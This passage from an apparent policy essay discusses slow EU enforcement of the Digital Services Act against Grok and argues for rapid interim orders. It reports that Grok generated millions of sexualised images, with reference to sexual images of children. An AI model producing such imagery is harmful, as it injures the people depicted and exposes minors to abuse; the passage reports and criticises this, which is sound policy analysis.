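Duties to reduce risk also depend on regulators acting in time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok made 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, but the two investigations have lasted more than ten months without a penalty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or better enforcement of those it has. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce the law over sexual images of children, they are unlikely to do better with content whose harm is more disputed. Careful investigation takes time, but the DSA lets the Commission order temporary measures in urgent cases before an investigation is finished. A rapid order to switch off one feature would have suited the Grok episode better than a large fine a year later.
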